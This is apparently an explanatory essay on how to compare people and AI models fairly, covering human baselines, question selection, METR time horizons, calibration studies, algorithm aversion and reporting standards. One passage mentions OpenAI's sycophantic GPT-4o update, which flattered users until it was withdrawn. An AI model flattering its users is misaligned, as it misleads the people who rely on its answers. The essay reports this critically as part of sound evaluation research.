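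### How developers correct models

The threat of a lawsuit can give a company a reason to correct its model's errors, though it can't deter the model itself. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan has made a stronger argument in the models' favour. Drawing on two of his own studies, he argues that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people.

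In 2004 Sendhil Mullainathan and Marianne Bertrand reported that fictitious job applications got 50 percent more replies with names common among white Americans than with names common among Black Americans. They had to send out résumés for months to show this, and the result gave them no practical way to change the minds of thousands of recruiters. In 2019 Mullainathan, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It underestimated how ill Black patients were because it predicted medical costs, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The researchers could find this in the program's records, and they worked with its maker to build a version that predicted health as well as costs, which reduced the bias by 84 percent.

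Researchers can also test language models with thousands of controlled questions, but it is less certain that the models can be corrected as easily. The hospital program produced a single score from a target that its makers could replace, whereas a language model's habits are spread over billions of weights, and a change that fixes one fault can cause another. OpenAI's sycophantic update reached all of GPT-4o's users at once, and withdrawing it removed the fault for all of them within days. No campaign could make millions of human advisers less flattering that fast. But OpenAI acted because the flattery was obvious, and a subtler fault in a widely used model could mislead just as many people for much longer.

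### Whether users notice

Developers can't correct errors that nobody notices, and users are often the only people who see a particular answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well users judge a model's answers by showing 301 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all since replaced, and asking them how likely each answer was to be correct.

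People overestimated the accuracy of the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Some of that may come from the choice of questions, because the researchers deliberately included many about which the models were unsure. Even someone who knew how accurate a model usually was would have overestimated its accuracy on these questions. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their ratings had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' own token probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong that didn't reach the reader.

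Longer explanations made this worse, because they made people more confident in an answer but no better at judging whether it was correct. On the multiple-choice questions, participants agreed with the model 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, so a doctor checking a medical answer might do much better. But someone who asks a model because she doesn't know the answer is in much the same position as the participants. In the experiment on Wikidata questions, people who didn't know the answer also became more overconfident after seeing a model's answer.

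Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin some explanations with "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure", and people lowered their confidence accordingly. When the researchers kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's token probability, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

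## What a fair comparison of people and models requires

The questions Steyvers and colleagues chose may have made people look worse at judging models' answers than they are. Researchers make several choices like this before anyone answers a question, and some can reverse the finding on whether people or models are more reliable.

### Which people

In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists in each field got 65 percent right. Skilled people from other fields got only 34 percent right, although they could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. GPT-4 beat the non-specialists with 39 percent but did far worse than the specialists. Newer models have overtaken both groups. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues,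 2026) reports scores on a selected part of the same test of about 70 percent for specialists and 85 to 88 percent for leading models.

A fair comparison also requires experts who have a reason to try. John Ayers and colleagues compared ChatGPT 3.5's answers to 195 medical questions with the answers doctors had given on Reddit. Raters judged 78 percent of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22 percent of the doctors'. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, uses this study to argue that when an AI beats people, the people's weak performance is often more striking than the AI's strength. The doctors were volunteers answering strangers, and their replies averaged about 50 words, while ChatGPT's averaged about 200. The study is a fair guide for a patient choosing between Reddit and ChatGPT, but it is weak evidence of how ChatGPT compares with a doctor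 in a clinic.

Familiarity with the job can matter even more than skill. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had outside contractors attempt software repairs that staff at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had already made in their own code. One repair took a staff member 5 minutes and a contractor 81. On the few repairs they compared, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. AI models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the staff's times would predict. A model reported to handle 80-minute tasks may therefore be doing work that takes an experienced employee only five minutes.

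Whether people work alone matters too, which is why ForecastBench's group of superforecasters is such a demanding standard.

### Which model

A model's score depends on its version, its instructions, its tools and how many attempts it gets. If a model has a 30 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 97 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Those ten attempts are much more useful to a programmer who can run each one and see which works than to a patient, who can't tell which of ten diagnoses is right.

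*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes testing the whole product, including any built-in tools, and giving people the same instructions, answer format and outside tools. The paper concedes that a model will then seem more intelligent with better software around it, much as a person would with a calculator. This is still the right choice for advice about trust, because people consult products and can usually look things up themselves.

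Human scores can also reflect help from AI. In one of the task sets that Kwa and colleagues used, people could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores. In another, the researchers had to exclude attempts by people who broke the rules by using AI tools.

### Which questions

Suppose a person and a model each get 80 percent of 1,000 questions right, with an average confidence of 80 percent. To make the test harder, a researcher keeps only 200 questions that models often miss.

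| | All 1,000 | The 200 kept | The 800 discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: right answers | 80% | 50% | 87.5% |
| Model: average confidence | 80% | 75% | 81.25% |
| Person: right answers | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Person: average confidence | 80% | 80% | 80% |

On the harder test, the model looks 25 points overconfident and the person looks perfectly calibrated, although neither has changed. On the full test, the model's underconfidence of about 6 points on the other 800 questions offset its overconfidence on these. The person's figures stay the same because the example assumes that people and the model find different questions hard. If people shared some of the model's weaknesses, the person would also do worse on the harder test, but probably by less. Keeping the questions that people often miss would reverse the result and make the person look overconfident, just as surprising quiz questions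 make people look overconfident in studies.

Kwa and colleagues point out that two well-known tests, HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, use questions selected because the best models of the time got them wrong. When Humanity's Last Exam came out in early 2025, its makers reported calibration errors above 70 percent for leading models. Most of those models got fewer than one question in ten right, so even moderate confidence would have produced a large calibration error. The result does reveal a fault, since a well-calibrated model would have had lower confidence on such hard questions. But it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would run into that fault.

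Leaked questions usually favour the model. Suppose a fifth of the questions and their answers were in its training data, and it gets all of those right but only 70 percent of the rest. Its score is 76 percent, just ahead of a person who gets 75 percent, although the person would score higher on questions new to both. The model might also be more confident on the leaked questions, which would make its confidence look more informative than it is. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend keeping test questions private and having an independent party check both the questions and the results.

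A test's answer key can be wrong, or a question may have no right answer. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine tests of social and common-sense judgment. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7 percent of the time. On a test of whether remarks were supportive, they agreed only 45 percent of the time, less than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The key listed "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, while people gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness. People answered with sliders instead of choosing an option, which may account for some of the disagreement. Even so, a model that scored 90 percent on such a test would have matched the key better than people did, but it wouldn't necessarily have better judgment.

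### Performance and competence

A fair test can also require different conditions for people and machines. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains why using a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what someone or something knows, and performance, which is what they do when tested. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the right form, so this is a failure of performance. A person who can't follow a Mandarin sentence because they never learned the language lacks competence.

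Psychologists who study babies have to separate what a baby knows from what it can do. Babies stare longer at an object that floats than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect things to fall. A baby who drops a toy may therefore know that it will fall but have poor control of its hands.

Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. Researchers can give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or give each a version of the task that suits it. Zhou and Firestone took the second approach with an image-recognition program that had to choose from a fixed list of labels. The program had labelled a meaningless pattern of bars a crossword puzzle, a mistake that no person seemed likely to make. When people had to choose from labels on the same list, they picked the program's answers more often than they would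 have by chance.

In a 2024 paper, Andrew Lampinen described a similar problem in an earlier comparison of people and language models. Researchers had tested both on nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", where each verb has to agree with the right noun. People did better, but they had received instructions and practice, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with a few examples, still much less than the people's training, the models did better than the people had, even on more deeply nested sentences. He also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

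*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) tried to even out the comparison by withholding practice from people. Each participant answered a single test question, with no warm-up. Models behaved largely as people did when the prompt included examples, but did worse than people when it didn't. The researchers admit that their conditions for people were contrived, because participants in most psychology experiments get some practice first.

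Some differences may remain under a fairer test. Firestone's example is a type of image-recognition network that could hardly tell whether two shapes were the same, which is trivial for people. None of his three remedies seemed able to explain this failure away. But Funke, Borowski and colleagues soon questioned whether such networks lack anything essential for such tasks, in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021). Better training can still remove a failure that remains under one set of fair tests.

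Performance under ordinary conditions matters more than competence to someone deciding whom to trust. A model that catches its own error only when given the right prompt still misleads a user who doesn't know that prompt. Competence matters more to developers, because they can use it to identify failures that better instructions might fix.

### Measuring people properly

Researchers who compare people with machines have often taken less care in testing the people. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) describe a claim, based on one human annotator, that a program had surpassed people at classifying images. They also found that reports of models beating people at language tasks left out basic facts, such as how many people took part and how much their scores varied.

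In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines, which are human results that researchers compare models against. Romero and colleagues, who include Wei, list problems with such baselines, including samples that are small or chosen for convenience, different test questions for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty. An estimate of uncertainty matters a great deal when the sample is small. For example, the lone volunteer in *Confidence Bench* could easily have scored 6 points higher or lower by luck.

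Romero and colleagues propose replacing the local group of volunteers with the population of the world. They rate a question's difficulty as

$$L = -\log_B p$$

where $p$ is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly and $B$ sets how much harder each level is than the one before. If $B$ is 10, a question that one person in ten could answer is at level 1, and one that only one person in a hundred could answer is at level 2. "Human level" would then mean the same thing on every test.

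Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues use language models to estimate $p$. They give the models a test's results and descriptions of the people who took it and of the wider population. To check the method, they had models predict a whole sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as its younger members. On a reasoning test, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On an international school exam in mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true results was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted results had a correlation of about 0.83, so the models seem to have made the estimates for that exam less accurate.

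Predicting the rest of a sample from part of it is also much easier than predicting results for the world's population from a sample. The proposal is a promising way to put test scores in a common unit, but the unit isn't reliable yet, and it measures accuracy rather than overconfidence. Patients would also usually rather know how a model compares with doctors than with everyone on Earth. Burnell and colleagues suggest a narrower comparison, reporting the share of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school that a model outperforms.

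### When people fail the task

METR's best-known measure of AI progress depends on how researchers treat people's failures. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. People failed nearly half of the 558 attempts that Kwa and colleagues collected on the longer tasks, and the researchers calculated task lengths from only the successful attempts.

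Suppose four engineers attempt a task. One finishes in one hour, one finishes in four, and two give up after six. Kwa and colleagues take the geometric mean of the successful times, which is two hours. Counting each failure as six hours would raise the mean to about 3.5 hours, which would still be too low because those two engineers hadn't finished. A model that completed such tasks half the time would have a horizon of two hours, even though half of the engineers also failed.

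Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the contractors' failures makes the models look worse than they are. They did so partly because many of the failures seemed to have causes that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of expertise. The contractors' pay also encouraged them to give up early on some tasks and move to others where they could expect to earn more. Those are good reasons to exclude the failures when measuring how hard a task is, but someone choosing between a model and a contractor also has to account for failures caused by things like boredom.

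Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the human contractors in the same way as for the models. It was about 90 minutes, though the contractors could be paid for up to 8 hours on each task. The model o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes, so by this calculation it was already ahead. The researchers consider the human figure artificially low because of the payment scheme.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests comparing the success rates of people and models directly and calling a model human-level only if it is at least as reliable as people at every task length. The result depends heavily on how well people do. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gets its title from this kind of comparison, which put Claude's horizon at about 845,000 years. But if better-paid engineers could do about twice as well on the longest tasks,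 Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be 35.9 minutes.

Other errors in METR's human data favour the models. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in people's times might reduce the strongest models' horizons by about 30 percent, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent. In a note METR (2026) published in January, one of the original paper's main authors says the measure was never meant to be precise for a particular model. He has more confidence in the trend over several years, which depends less on how METR treats people's failures.

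### Judging the same mistake differently

Even with a fair test, people may judge a mistake more harshly if a machine made it. In a 2015 study, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, with money at stake. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

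Later experiments have shown that this isn't a general dislike of machines. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm, but they usually hadn't seen the algorithm err. In 2021 Laetitia Renier and colleagues had people read about mistakes made by either a person or an algorithm. People felt more negatively about the algorithm's mistakes and accepted them less, but they also blamed the algorithm less than the person.

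Judging a program's error more harshly than a person's can be reasonable, because a program with a faulty formula will repeat the mistake on every bill, while a tired clerk who adds up one bill wrongly will probably get the next one right. But Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could see which forecaster had the better record, and many still chose the one likely to earn them less.

This bias matters most when graders have to decide how serious an error is. The journalists who graded AI assistants' answers about the news, for example, knew they were grading AI. Researchers can reduce it by mixing answers from people and models and hiding which is which, though graders may recognise a chatbot's style.

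### A person with a model against a person alone

All these comparisons treat the person and the model as alternatives, but most people who consult a model can still decide what to do with its answer. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should pay much more attention to how well people do with a model's help. They propose a programming study with four conditions: a person alone, a model alone, a person and a model working together, and a person and a model taking turns. The study would record how often people rightly accept or reject the model's suggestions, and how well they do without the model afterwards.

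This objection is reasonable, because the most accurate model isn't always the best adviser. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which making a model more accurate could make people and the model perform worse as a team, because people found the model's mistakes harder to predict. A slightly less accurate model may do less harm if people can recognise its errors.

But beating a person who works alone is a low standard. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. A hospital that tested only doctors with and without a model could miss that the doctors were overruling the model when it was right. Accuracy can also improve while confidence gets worse, as happened with the people who saw models' answers to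 the Wikidata questions.

Studies of teams of people and models therefore need to test the model alone as well as the person alone. Kulveit and colleagues agree that testing models separately is useful, especially as a cheap first check. Tests with people take longer and cost more, and their results depend on the participants' skill at using AI.

### What a study should report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, already asks developers for many of the necessary details about human baselines. When researchers checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against it, in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), they found that some recommended details were missing from all three. Before readers can trust a verdict on people and models, they need to know:

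- how many people took part, how the researchers recruited and paid them, and what experience they had with the task
- which version of the model the researchers tested, with what prompt and tools, and how many attempts it had
- any differences in the questions, instructions, practice, time or tools that people and models received
- how the researchers chose the questions, which ones they discarded, and whether the model could have seen them in training
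- how they counted failures, skipped questions and answers that a scoring program couldn't read
- how uncertain the results are, and how much people's scores varied
- whether the graders knew which answers came from a model.
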